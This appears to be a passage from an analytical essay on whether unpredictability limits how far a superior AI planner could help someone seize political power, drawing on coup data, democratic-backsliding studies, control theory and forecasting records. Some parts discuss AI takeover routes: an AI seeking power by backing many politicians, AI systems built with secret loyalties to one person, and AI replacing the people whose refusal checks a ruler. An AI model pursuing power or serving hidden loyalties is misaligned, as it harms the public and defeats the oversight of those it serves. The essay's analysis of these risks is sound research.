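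A planner can cause such a correlation itself. If the adviser has a mistaken theory of what army officers want, it will make the same mistake with every officer. Running a thousand copies of the adviser wouldn't fix this, because they would all share the theory. Zhao cites an analysis of AI systems that attempted the same tasks several times. In 83% of cases, a system's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases.

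### Poker, trading and $35 on Kalshi

Poker offers nearly ideal conditions for small advantages to add up. A professional can play thousands of hands, risk a small part of her money on each, and leave a table where the others play too well. In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. Holding that many presidential elections, at one every four years, would take 480,000 years.

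Trading can offer similar conditions. Astral Codex Ten reports that the founder of an AI forecasting company said his system had turned $35 into $2 million, about 57,000 times the original stake, in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. A small edge could in principle produce such a gain. A trader with a 55% chance of winning each even-money bet, who staked 10% of their money every time, would typically need about 2,200 successive bets, or roughly ten a day. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems can bet on hundreds of markets a week, while a person may need hours to find and study one.

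Another seven months at the same rate would have turned the $2 million into more than $100 billion. When Astral Codex Ten asked whether this would happen, the founder said no, because Kalshi had only so much easy money, his system had already taken it, and other people's AI systems had begun to compete for the rest. His gains had depended on other bettors' mistakes, which became scarcer as he and his rivals exploited them. His success is also not typical of bettors, almost all of whom lose, according to The Currency's *why almost everyone loses except a few sharks on prediction markets*.

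*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, describes a debate with someone who argued that there is something like an efficient market for political power, in which any easy profit disappears as soon as people notice it. On this view, society learns to resist each new method of manipulation, whereas a computer with a security flaw stays open to attack until someone repairs it. Suppose the prime minister's rivals work out his adviser's methods after 20 contests, and his chance of winning each later contest falls back to 50%. His chance of winning most of 101 contests is then 58% instead of 84%.

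The essay replies that revolutions are common and that dictators have kept power for life, so the market can't be very efficient. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks society always adapts in time, but it doesn't show that a planner could keep the same advantage through hundreds of contests. A dictator may need to surprise his opponents only once, and may then be able to stop them from adapting by arresting them.

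### How many contests does a struggle for power contain?

Nobody has counted the separate decisions in a struggle for power, and the total would depend on what counts as a decision. A government makes thousands of small choices a year, but few of them decide who rules. In a twenty-year career, a politician might fight five national elections. If he has a 55% chance of winning each, he has a 59% chance of winning most of them and a 5% chance of winning all five.

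A planner's edge could add up fastest on small decisions. The adviser could write a thousand versions of a campaign letter, send each to a few hundred voters and learn within days which worked best. A bad letter would do almost no harm, and the next one could be better. A thousand small improvements might raise the prime minister's chance of winning the election from 50% to 55%, or even to 70%, but the country votes only once, and the prime minister could still lose. Most of the luck that the letters can't remove, such as a bank failure in the last week, affects every voter at once.

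A small advantage also helps less when there are many rivals. In *How often does the best team win?* (2017), the better team won 56% of baseball games on neutral ground. A team with that chance in each game has about a 93% chance of winning more than half of a 162-game season. But *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) estimates that the best team finishes with the best record only 31% of the time, because it has to finish ahead of every other team, including a second-best team that beats the weaker ones almost as often.

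*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the best performer takes the whole prize, even a tiny lead can be enough to win it. That is true if performance alone determines the ranking, but if luck also plays a part, as in baseball or an election, a tiny lead only slightly raises the chance of winning.

A planner can enter more contests by supporting many people at once. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that an AI system seeking power for itself could back a portfolio of ambitious politicians and put more effort into those who made progress. If each of 50 politicians had an independent 2% chance of taking over a country, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeded. But the exposure of one might give away the others, so their chances might be far from independent. The method also works only for a planner that doesn't mind who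 wins, so it wouldn't help the prime minister, who wants to rule his country himself.

### Do early gains make later contests easier?

In politics, winning one contest often changes the chance of winning the next, which we have ignored so far. A leader who wins an election can appoint judges, reward supporters and change the electoral law. In 2010 the Hungarian party Fidesz, led by Viktor Orbán, and its small ally won two-thirds of the seats in parliament with 53% of the vote. They rewrote the constitution and the electoral law, and in 2014 they won two-thirds of the seats again with only 45% of the vote. Both the new rules and a divided opposition helped them.

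Winning can also unite everyone else against the winner. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* illustrates this by rating countries like chess players. It puts Germany about 400 points above Poland in 1939, which in chess means a 91% chance of winning. By 1941 it puts Germany and its allies about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which means a 15% chance. These figures are guesses made in hindsight, but they show how an actor can win every early contest and still become the weaker side.

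The next table uses gambler's ruin again, with five stakes on each side. In the first row, the prime minister's chance in each contest stays at 55%. In the second, it rises by five points for each win he is ahead and falls by five for each win he is behind. In the third, his rivals unite against him when he leads, so his chance falls by five points for each win he is ahead, but nobody helps him when he is behind.

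| | Chance of final victory at the start | After winning the first contest | After losing the first contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier results make no difference | 73% | 81% | 64% |
| Success brings more success | 67% | 82% | 48% |
| Rivals unite against him when he leads | 53% | 58% | 46% |

In this example, self-reinforcing gains reduce the better planner's chance of winning from 73% to 67%, because they also reinforce its opponent's lucky wins. If the planner loses the first contest, it is no longer the favourite. Self-reinforcement makes a struggle more decisive, but it gives the more skilful side fewer chances to recover from early bad luck. It would favour the planner more clearly if the planner could choose the first contest and make sure of winning it. The prime minister has this advantage to some extent, since he already holds office.

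History is a poor guide to how strong self-reinforcement is, because rulers as a group can appear to become safer over time even when no individual ruler does. Research on AI agents has the same problem. Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent runs a constant risk of failure throughout a task. He later concluded that the risk probably falls as the task goes on. Zhao shows that the usual data on success and task length can't establish that the risk falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same pattern.

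Suppose that half of all new autocrats face a 30% risk of overthrow every year, and the other half face a 5% risk. In their first year the average risk is 17.5%. By the sixth year most of the vulnerable ones have been overthrown, so the average risk among the survivors is only 9.5%, although no individual ruler has become any safer. A vulnerable ruler who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that he needed to survive just a few dangerous years, when his own risk would still be 30% in the sixth.

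## Can a planner steer events that it cannot predict?

An autocrat who can't know how long he will last can still react each day to what happened the day before. The fourth step of the ceiling argument is that a strategist can choose the better of two plans only as far as he can foresee where each one leads. That is true of someone who can't change his plan once he has chosen it. But a sailor can cross an ocean without knowing next week's winds, because he changes course whenever the wind does. If politics works the same way, a planner could reach a distant goal using only short-range forecasts.

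A planner that observes what happened, corrects for it and plans again is using what engineers call feedback. Suppose a prime minister wants to keep the price of bread steady, because a high price angers the cities and a low one angers the farmers. Unrelated events move the price up or down by about 1% a month. If he fixes his grain policy in advance and never changes it, after 25 months the price will typically be 5% from where he wants it. If he instead buys or sells enough grain each month to close half the gap, the price will typically be only about 1.2% away, however many months pass, even though his forecasts are no better.

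### How far ahead a steering planner has to look

A planner that corrects its course can still use forecasts. In model predictive control, a standard engineering method, the controller finds the best plan for the period its forecasts cover, carries out only the first move, and then plans again with new information. *The Power of Predictions in Online Control* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) analyses this method for linear systems, which respond in proportion to each push. It finds that the method is close to the best possible, and that the benefit of each extra step of foresight shrinks exponentially. Both results hold even if an opponent chooses the disturbances, as long as their size is limited.

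To apply their formula to the price of bread, suppose the prime minister's monthly penalty is the square of the price gap plus the square of his correction, with the gap and the correction measured in percentage points.

| Price shocks he knows in advance | Average monthly cost |
|---|---|
| None | 1.618 |
| The next month's | 0.618 |
| The next two months' | 0.472 |
| The next three months' | 0.451 |
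| All future shocks | 0.447 |

One month's warning gives the planner 85% of the benefit of perfect foresight, and two months' gives him 98%. This depends on corrections taking little effort. If each correction took a hundred times as much effort, he would need ten months' warning to get 85% of the benefit.

Yu and colleagues assumed exact forecasts, but when forecasts contain errors, looking further ahead can do harm. In simulations with very noisy forecasts, *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (2025) found that a controller did best when it looked 20 steps ahead. Ten steps were too few, and results got worse between 30 and 100. *On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions* (2021) concludes that a controller should ignore long-range forecasts when its forecasts are poor and disturbances are only mild. According to *Predictive Control and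 Regret Analysis of Non-Stationary MDP with Look-ahead Information* (2024), errors in near-term forecasts do more damage than errors of the same size in distant ones.

The economists Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, reached a similar result for people who have to adapt to changing conditions, such as a firm facing uncertain prices. If changing course costs nothing, short-range forecasts are a perfect substitute for long-range ones, because the distant future eventually becomes the near future. Changing course usually costs something, and a sudden large change costs more than several small ones, so knowing early has some value. But this value falls quickly as forecasts look further ahead. With adjustment costs that Millner and Heyen consider fairly large, and a discount rate of about 5% per period, their formula gives expectations about conditions five periods ahead only a twentieth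 of the weight of expectations about the present.

### Controlling chaos with small nudges

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed that tiny adjustments can keep a chaotic system in a regular, repeating pattern. A chaotic system contains many patterns that it would repeat for ever if nothing disturbed it. They are unstable, so the slightest disturbance pushes the system away and it never settles into one by itself, but it keeps passing close to them. The controller picks a pattern, waits until the system comes near it, and then nudges the system back each time it starts to drift away. The controller can find the patterns and work out the nudges from past measurements, without knowing the system's equations.

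*The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) explains the method with the same rule as the invented arms race, but with a multiplier of 3.8 instead of 4. If x is this year's spending as a share of the maximum, next year's is 3.8 × x × (1 − x). Spending of 73.7% would stay the same every year. Any small deviation from that level grows 1.8-fold each year and alternates between above and below it, so a deviation of one percentage point would reach about 61 points in seven years if it kept growing at that rate.

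Now suppose the finance minister can change the multiplier slightly by approving more or less of what the generals request. If spending is one point too high, the treasury will cut back too far next year, so he raises the multiplier for one year. The increase he needs is 3.8 × (2 × 0.737 − 1) × 0.01 ÷ (0.737 × 0.263), or about 0.093.

| Year | Spending without a correction | Spending with corrections |
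|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| 1 | 71.8% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 76.9% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 67.6% | 73.7% |
| 4 | 83.3% | 73.7% |
| 5 | 53.0% | 73.7% |
| 6 | 94.7% | 73.7% |
| 7 | 19.2% | 73.7% |

In the second year he needs a change of only about 0.008 in the other direction, and after that almost none until something new disturbs spending. He never has to forecast more than a year ahead.

Ott and colleagues point out that chaos can be an advantage to a controller. In a stable system a small push has only a small effect, while a chaotic system offers many patterns to choose from, and a small push is enough to hold any of them. Boccaletti and colleagues list successful experiments in controlling chaos in lasers, a chemical reaction, a magnetic ribbon and a rabbit's heart. In 2000 they still regarded the control of patterns in systems spread out in space, such as turbulent fluids, as an open question.

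### Does politics allow this kind of control?

The finance minister succeeds because he sees each year's spending in time to act, knows how it will respond to a change in the multiplier, can change the multiplier enough, and has nobody working against him. Politics meets these conditions to varying degrees.

Governments observe some things quickly, such as prices and votes in parliament, but they may learn that a general is disloyal only when he acts. Delay matters because a controller with old information has to predict the present. If the minister's figure for spending is five years old and was wrong by 0.1 points at the time, his estimate of current spending will be wrong by about 1.9 points. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) adapted the method to systems that change about as fast as anyone can measure and respond to them. The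 controller in that paper calculates each nudge one or more cycles in advance, so it needs a longer forecast.

It is less clear how good a model of politics the planner needs. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine can act intelligently by reacting to what it senses. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this fails for any agent that is good at a wide range of goals with several stages. Such an agent's choices reveal how likely each action is to lead to each next state. If p is the true probability, the error in the revealed one is at most

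√(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the number of stages the agent can handle and δ is how far its success rate falls short of the best possible one. Take an event with a 50% chance and an agent that succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. If it can handle goals with 11 stages, the error is at most 24 percentage points. With 101 stages, it is at most about 7. Agents that care only about the next step need no such model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings or act partly at random.

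Steering therefore requires an agent to predict what each move is likely to do next, but not what the world will look like after a hundred moves. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a model needs to capture only what matters for its purpose. The prime minister's adviser could manage a vote of confidence with a good model of forty wavering members and no theory of history. Richens and colleagues add that where nobody can learn a good model in advance, an agent has to learn as it goes, and only as fast as the world responds. An adviser that can simulate a million cabinet crises overnight would still have perhaps one real crisis a year to learn from.

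The planner also needs enough influence to correct errors. If the finance minister can change the multiplier by at most 0.1, he can correct errors of up to about 1.1 points. After a bigger shock, he has to wait for spending to wander back on its own. With a multiplier of 4, for which the exact frequencies are known, spending comes within one point of its balancing level in only about one year out of 68. Boccaletti and colleagues explain that in a simple system like this one, halving the largest change a controller can make typically doubles the wait, though other methods can guide a system towards its target much sooner. Ott and colleagues say their method is ineffective if shocks often knock the system away again.

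Politics fits the last condition worst, because many people are trying to steer the same events in different directions. A rival who lowered the multiplier by 0.093 would cancel the minister's correction. Yu and colleagues allow for hostile disturbances, but not for an opponent who can take away the controls, as a prime minister's opponents can by winning a court case or removing him from office. The case for steering is therefore good for things that a government measures often and can influence directly, such as prices or a majority in parliament, but much weaker for the loyalty of an army that rivals are also courting.

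### The argument over pinball

Heninger's pinball essay drew the fullest debate about steering. He inferred that skill at the game has a ceiling because the ball's path can't be predicted beyond twelve bounces. Critics on the forum where he posted the essay replied that this limit applies to a ball that nobody is touching, so one can infer little from it about how many points a good player can score.

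Heninger noted that expert pinball players avoid the chaos by sending the ball up safe ramps. This works because those ramps also score points. He suspected that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back. A politician's opponents also have an incentive to create chaos. A prime minister may prefer to govern through routine budgets and appointments, but the opposition can call a general strike or force a referendum.

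Other critics said that a superintelligence wouldn't accept the rules of pinball and could put a magnet under the table or reprogram the scoreboard. This is a fair objection to treating politics as a game with fixed rules, since people who seize power usually break them. But a planner would have to compete for the power to change the rules. A prime minister who can rewrite the electoral law at will, for example, has already overcome much of the resistance that made his future uncertain.

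Another reply was that if chaos is common and chaotic systems are impossible to predict, humans shouldn't be able to plan either, yet they build cities and fly to the moon. People must have found many regularities in the world, and nobody has shown that few remain to be found. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from chaos alone that people are near the limit of what planning can achieve. But it doesn't show that many regularities remain to be found in politics, which has to be judged from evidence like the forecasting records.

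The critics' most useful point was that speed, force and good prediction can replace one another. An upside-down pendulum will stay upright if its pivot vibrates fast enough, without any measurement or forecasting. The hot, turbulent gas in a fusion reactor would escape almost at once, but fast controllers can hold it in place. On this view, the sensitivity that makes a system hard to predict also makes it easy to steer, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect.

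Defenders of the limit answered that the controller has to keep intervening. If it loses contact with the system, its influence soon disappears among other disturbances. A less clever opponent can also undo a clever intervention by observing and correcting more often. A system's sensitivity to small pushes doesn't help a planner who can't tell which push to make. The mathematician John von Neumann hoped people would learn to control unstable weather with small, well-chosen interventions. Forecasts have improved greatly since he died in 1957, but people still can't steer hurricanes.

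The critics' examples are also machines in which a single controller faces no opponent, so they don't show how much a planner could steer politics.

### Plans that need little foresight

A planner can also choose goals and methods that depend less on how events turn out. Robust decision making is a method for problems where nobody knows the probabilities or agrees on how the world works. Analysts test each plan against many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and try to improve it. They often prefer a plan that does reasonably well in most futures to one that does best in the most likely one.

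The table applies this to the prime minister, using invented chances that he will still be in office after five years. The last column shows the most that each plan could fall short of the best plan for whichever future occurs.

| Plan | Economy grows | Recession | Army splits | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint a loyal general | 80% | 60% | 10% | 40 points |
| Have a friend buy the broadcaster | 90% | 30% | 50% | 30 points |
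| Change army commanders every year | 70% | 55% | 45% | 20 points |

Changing commanders is never the best plan, but it is never far behind, so he can choose it without knowing which future is coming. If the economy grows, however, he will have a 70% chance of survival when another plan would have given him 90%. He also still needs a causal forecast for every cell of the table. An adviser that is wrong about how officers react to yearly changes of command will recommend the wrong plan, however many futures it considers.

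Keeping options open can work for similar reasons. In *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, Padgett and Ansell (1993) studied how Cosimo de' Medici came to dominate Florence. The city's elite was divided into groups with few ties to one another, and only his family had links to all of them. Because the groups rarely shared information, he could tell them different things with little risk of discovery, according to Scientia's *The Social Context of Innovation*, a profile of Padgett's research. He kept his aims unclear and took opportunities as they came. His enemies exiled him in 1433, but a friendlier government recalled him within a year, and he became the most powerful man in the city.

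Cosimo's rise shows that someone can gain great power without a detailed long-range plan, but not how often this approach works, since historians have less reason to study ambitious bankers who kept their options open and never gained power. His rise also depended on groups that didn't talk to each other, which would be harder to find in a country with a free press.

A planner who waits for an opening needs patience more than foresight. If a crisis that would let an outsider take power has a 5% chance of happening each year, there is a 64% chance of at least one in twenty years. An extremist party can wait that long, but a prime minister whose term is about to end can't.

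A planner may do better by reducing the number of things that can go wrong. If his government depends on six small parties, each with an independent 10% chance of walking out in a given year, there is a 47% chance that at least one will. If he can govern with only two of them, the chance falls to 19%, although he is no better at predicting what any party will do. But the four parties he drops may turn to the courts or street protests, where he has less experience of their behaviour and fewer ways to influence it.

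### Where intelligence pays, and where mistakes are final

If success depends on steering, a superior planner gains most from speed and better short-range models. Suppose a rumour that the army is about to mutiny doubles its audience every six hours. An adviser that answers it after six hours has to persuade twice the original audience, while a human staff that takes two days has to persuade 256 times the original audience. Better forecasts of events five years away wouldn't help with this.

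This weakens the ceiling argument, but it also supports Barak and Edelman's view that opponents with good short-term AI tools could compete with a planner that has better long-range foresight. The danger is greatest when one side has fast, accurate AI and the other doesn't.

Steering fails when there is no chance to correct a mistake. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), the AEA's summary of Millner and Heyen's work, gives the example of a farmer who has to choose a crop at the start of the season and can't change it when the weather turns. In the table's example, one of the prime minister's two moves will strengthen him for five years, the other will do nothing, and he will find out after a year whether he chose correctly. The table shows how many good years he can expect.

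| | His adviser picks the right move 50% of the time | His adviser picks the right move 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| He can switch after a year | 4.5 years | 4.6 years |
| He can't switch | 2.5 years | 3.0 years |

The better adviser is worth five times as much when the choice is final. The proof by Richens and colleagues also assumes that an agent can get from any state of the world to any other, which rules out irreversible mistakes such as a failed coup. Even after a successful coup, its leader cannot go back to being an ordinary politician.

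A careful planner would put off irreversible steps until it had learned as much as possible from reversible ones. The prime minister can test the police with minor illegal orders before he tells them to arrest the judges, but each test also warns the judges.

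## Which routes to unchecked power depend on long-range prediction?

How far ahead a power-seeker has to predict depends on how he tries to take power. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses three ways advanced AI might let a few people do so. In a military coup, they turn the existing armed forces against the government. In a gradual takeover, an elected leader dismantles the courts and other checks on his power. In the third, a private group builds its own AI-controlled force.

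| | Military coup | Gradual takeover | Self-built force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the result is clear | Days | Years, usually with at least one election | Probably years, but there is no precedent |
| Uncertain steps | Few, but nearly all have to work | Dozens, and the leader can lose some | Many while building it |
| Can the actor undo a step? | Hardly ever | Often, early on | Until the force acts |
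| Chances to correct course | A few hours or days | After every vote, ruling or protest | Many before it acts, few afterwards |
| Most important forecast | What officers will do this week | The next vote or ruling | Whether anyone will notice or catch up |

### Coups are over in days

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) provides the standard count of coups. It records 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. A later version of the data has 491 attempts, according to *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, and 245 successes up to 2024, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*. About half the attempts succeeded in both versions.

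Powell and Thyne count illegal, open attempts by soldiers or other insiders to remove the head of the government and call an attempt successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and warned at the time that substantial revisions to the data were coming.

Most plotters have worse than even odds. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* points out that failure can mean prison, exile or death, so plotters don't act without some assurance of success. Suppose 100 groups of officers start plotting, and 60 give up or get caught before they act. If half of the other 40 succeed, the recorded success rate for attempts will be 50%, but only 20% of the plots will have succeeded. Quartz's *Coups d’etat have become less common but more successful* reported in 2016 that attempts had become rarer and more likely to succeed. Plotters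 may have become more skilful, or those with little chance may have stopped trying. Success rates also vary widely between countries. Nine of 13 attempts succeeded in Haiti, and none of 13 in Venezuela.

A coup is largely a coordination game, so its leaders need to judge what a few commanders will do that week, not how the country will change over five years.

Moving this fast leaves almost no time to correct a mistake. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law late in the evening of 3 December 2024. Members of parliament got past the police and soldiers around the building, some by climbing its fence, and voted to end martial law less than three hours after he declared it. Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn, and the constitutional court removed him from office four months later.

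Powell and Thyne's definition doesn't cover Yoon, because he already led the government, and it wouldn't cover the prime minister either. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* calls a leader's use of unconstitutional means to stay in power an "autocoup", and studies such cases alongside coups. So the 50% success rate is better evidence of the generals' chances of removing the prime minister than of his own chances of staying.

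Seven days is also a short time for someone who wants lasting power. In Burkina Faso, Paul-Henri Damiba seized power in January 2022 and lost it to another coup that September. Both coups succeeded by Powell and Thyne's definition. Damiba needed to see only a few days ahead to take power, but he would have needed to see much further ahead to keep it.

### Elected leaders take years

The Varieties of Democracy project scores countries on electoral democracy from 0 to 1, and records an episode of decline when a country's score falls by at least 0.1 in a sustained slide. In a 2021 study, Vanessa Boese and colleagues found 59 such episodes in democracies since 1993, and 36 of those democracies had broken down. They also found that since 1900, only about one democracy in five had avoided breakdown once a decline of this size began.

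Elected leaders who get that far therefore seem to do better than coup plotters, but many of their gains don't last. In 2025, Marina Nord and colleagues reported that 52% of episodes of decline since 1900 had soon turned into a recovery, as had 73% of those in the last thirty years. About 90% of the recoveries brought democracy back to its earlier level or higher. These findings are consistent with Boese's, because a country can lose its democracy and regain it a few years later. Nord and colleagues also included declines in countries that were already autocracies.

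Both studies overstate a new leader's chances because they count only declines that have already become substantial, and so leave out any leader whose own party stops him in his first year.

The length of a takeover can vary widely. Jair Bolsonaro governed Brazil for one four-year term before losing re-election. Poland's Law and Justice party weakened the courts over eight years and then lost its majority in 2023. In Turkey, more than fourteen years passed between the first election victory of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party and the 2017 referendum that greatly expanded the president's powers.

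The leader of a fourteen-year campaign for unchecked power needs to predict events only about as far as the next election, which is roughly how far ahead forecasters have shown skill. He can drop an unpopular bill, wait for a friendlier court and try again. He can even lose elections and recover, as Viktor Orbán did in Hungary, losing in 2002 and 2006 before winning in 2010.

The steps become harder to reverse as they accumulate. A leader who has prosecuted his opponents and enriched his friends may go to prison if he loses office, so an election defeat becomes dangerous and he may be tempted to risk everything on a single attempt to keep power. In 2025 Brazil's supreme court convicted Bolsonaro of plotting a coup to stay in power after his defeat and sentenced him to 27 years in prison.

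### Forecasting American democracy

Forecasters have recorded probabilities for dozens of possible steps away from democracy in the United States, which makes the country a useful test of how predictable a gradual takeover would be. In December 2025, Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, launched 39 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. Each question covers one possible event, with separate forecasts for 2025–26 and 2027–28. The *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* is the average of the probabilities.

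By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events that an index was then tracking for 2025–26 had occurred, according to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound* (2026). They included pardons for at least ten people linked to the president and investigations of at least five leading universities. Four of the 11 had happened before the index began. Of the other seven, five were the events Metaculus forecasters had thought most likely, and two were events they had given only a 13% and a 7% chance.

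The total of 11 is hard to interpret on its own. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* notes that Bright Line Watch chose the questions in 2025, when some of these threats were already in the news, so comparing with earlier years may exaggerate the decline.

Bright Line Watch also compared the Metaculus forecasts with those of three AI systems and, for six of the events, with the views of 568 political scientists. The table shows some of the largest disagreements between Metaculus and the AI systems.

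| Event | Metaculus | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior military leader enters politics, 2025–26 | 7% | 24% | 100% | 99% | Had already happened |
| Firm gets a $100 million benefit after $1 million goes to a group linked to the president, 2025–26 | 13% | 31% | 97% | 92% | Had already happened |
| A state loses its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, 2025–26 | 3% | 5% | 98% | 61% | AI systems' evidence judged insufficient |
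| At least two losing candidates refuse to concede, 2025–26 | 17% | 42% | 26% | 37% | Open until the end of 2026 |
| Officials tell law enforcement not to enforce a federal court order, 2027–28 | 45% | 11% | 15% | 17% | Open |
| President's net worth reaches four times its earlier value, 2027–28 | 66% | 19% | 31% | 14% | Open |

Much of the disagreement about 2025–26 was about what had already happened. Preseen and FutureSearch had found that a former vice admiral filed to run for Congress in January, less than six months after leaving active duty, which met the terms of the question. The Metaculus forecasters missed this, even though Bright Line Watch used their forecasts from August, later than the AI systems' forecasts from June and July. In other cases, such as the state law, Preseen read too much into its evidence.

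The Metaculus forecasts and the typical AI forecast had a correlation of 0.88 for 2027–28, which had not yet begun, compared with 0.30 for 2025–26. So the AI systems' most visible advantage came from reading public facts carefully. That would help a planner decide what to do this month, but it isn't evidence that the planner can predict events years ahead.

A forecast that Walsh introduced in Vox at the start of 2026 gave a 60% chance that the Varieties of Democracy project would stop classing the United States as a liberal democracy. American Values' *US Democracy Is Backsliding, 3 Separate Reports Say* describes the project doing so, but the new rating covered 2025, which had already ended when the forecast was published.

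Taking a step also doesn't guarantee getting something out of it. The political scientists estimated a 79% chance of charges if the Justice Department announced an investigation of a leading Democrat in 2027–28, but only a 7% chance of a conviction by the end of 2030. They estimated a 27% chance that, if a losing candidate in 2026 refused to concede, the winner would not take office by the end of January. Bright Line Watch cautions that some respondents may not have assumed that the first event had happened. FutureSearch explicitly made this mistake once, and AI systems have shown the same weakness with conditional questions elsewhere.

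### What the midterms settled

Before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, human and AI forecasters agreed that nobody was likely to block the certification of a result. The 31 specialists surveyed in Rakich's *31 election experts weigh in on whether Trump will interfere* (2026) also doubted that anyone would overturn an election, but they thought federal agents might disrupt voting.

The most serious challenge came in Alaska. Falconer (2026), in *Alaska governor casts doubt on certifying election if Peltola wins*, reported the governor's threat five days before the vote. The Justice Department also sued because another candidate on the ballot had the same name as the Republican senator, Dan Sullivan. It wanted to stop certification if the senator lost by fewer votes than his namesake received. A judge dismissed the suit, and the senator lost to Mary Peltola by 12,561 votes, more than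 the 4,767 votes his namesake received. Hanson (2026), in *Dan Sullivan Concedes Alaska Senate Race While Citing Election Probes*, reported that Alaska certified the result on 23 November and the senator conceded the next day.

Potter (2026), in *More Work Ahead After a Historic Election*, writes that the feared seizures of ballots never happened and that nobody challenged certification anywhere else. He credits large margins of victory and his own organisation's court cases against the administration. If he is right about the margins, equally well-informed forecasters could have been wrong in a closer year.

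The forecasts about refusals to concede were still open in early December. Doug Jones, the Democratic candidate for governor of Alabama, refused to concede on election night (Everett, 2026, *Doug Jones refuses to concede governor's election to Tommy Tuberville*). But one refusal isn't enough to settle the forecasts, and a candidate may still concede weeks later, as Sullivan did after three weeks. The *New York Times*, quoted in Political Wire's *The Concession Call Is No Longer a Given* (2026), suggested that refusals might be more common than ever, while *Wired*, quoted in Political Wire's *Election Deniers Not Contesting Their Massive Losses* (2026), found that people who had predicted a rigged vote seemed to be accepting defeat.

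After adjusting for the political scientists' past pessimism, Bright Line Watch put their forecast at a 14% chance that two or more candidates in competitive races will hold out. The middle AI forecast was 37%. If fewer than two hold out, the political scientists will have the better Brier score, 0.02 against 0.14. If two or more do, the AI forecast will have the better score, 0.40 against 0.74.

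There is good reason for the adjustment. Before the 2022 midterms, experts put the chance that more than two high-profile Republicans would refuse to concede at roughly 75%, according to the University of Rochester. Metaculus, which worded its question differently, records that fewer than two candidates for governor or senator refused to concede. Bright Line Watch's *Concessions and non-concessions in the 2020 and 2022 elections for Congress* found that 8% of defeated Republican candidates for Congress refused that year.

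Further ahead, the forecasts depend on one event, the 2028 presidential election. The political scientists rated American democracy at 60 out of 100 in July 2026. They expected a rating of 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins, 67 if a Republican wins without Donald Trump's endorsement, and 49 if a Republican wins with it. So someone who can't predict the election can't say whether these experts' ratings will rise or fall. A planner working for one of the candidates could ignore 2032 for now and concentrate on winning.

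### What AI would add

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways in which advanced AI could make it easier for a few people to seize power. Most of what it describes doesn't require the AI to predict politics.

Their main concern is that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Even dictators have depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse. If AI systems loyal to one person did these jobs, he wouldn't have to predict who would refuse. The Soviet plotters of 1991 gave up partly because they doubted their own troops, and reliably obedient machines would have removed that doubt. The ceiling argument barely applies here, because the ruler would replace the unpredictable people instead of predicting them.

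He would still depend on people until the machines had replaced them. Legislators would have to fund the systems, officers accept them and engineers build them, probably over years. But opponents can also watch such a slow build-up, which resembles the weapons programmes that specialists forecast accurately over 25 years. Rules about whom military AI obeys would matter most during this period.

Davidson and colleagues also warn of secret loyalties, where someone involved in developing an AI system makes it serve them without its users knowing. This route depends mainly on concealment. If auditors had a 15% chance of discovering the loyalty each year, the chance of exposure within five years would be 56%, however well the plotter understood politics.

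Their remaining concern is that a small group might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons. The ceiling argument is about strategy. The other abilities can produce results within days or weeks, and their users can see fairly soon whether they work. Exclusive access also undermines Barak and Edelman's optimism, which assumes that a planner's opponents will have good AI tools of their own.

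Even if the ceiling argument is right, it limits only part of what Davidson and colleagues fear. Their proposed safeguards include auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and sharing the most powerful capabilities among several institutions, and neither depends on how predictable politics is.

### One plotter or many

Even if unpredictability leaves each planner with only a small chance of success, it can be likely that at least one succeeds when many try. This applies to plotters who have nothing to do with one another, as well as to an AI system that backs many politicians at once. If the leaders of 30 countries each have an independent 3% chance of gaining unchecked power, there is a 60% chance that at least one succeeds. If AI advice doubled each leader's chance to 6%, the chance of at least one success would rise to 84%.

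AI could also let more people try, because each would need fewer accomplices. Even without better plans, if 100 plotters each had the original 3% chance of success, there would be a 95% chance that at least one succeeded.

In most years since 1950, at least one coup has succeeded, though nobody could have said far in advance which officers would win. Plotters have succeeded about 245 times in that period, or roughly three times a year, but the average country has had a successful coup only about once in fifty years.

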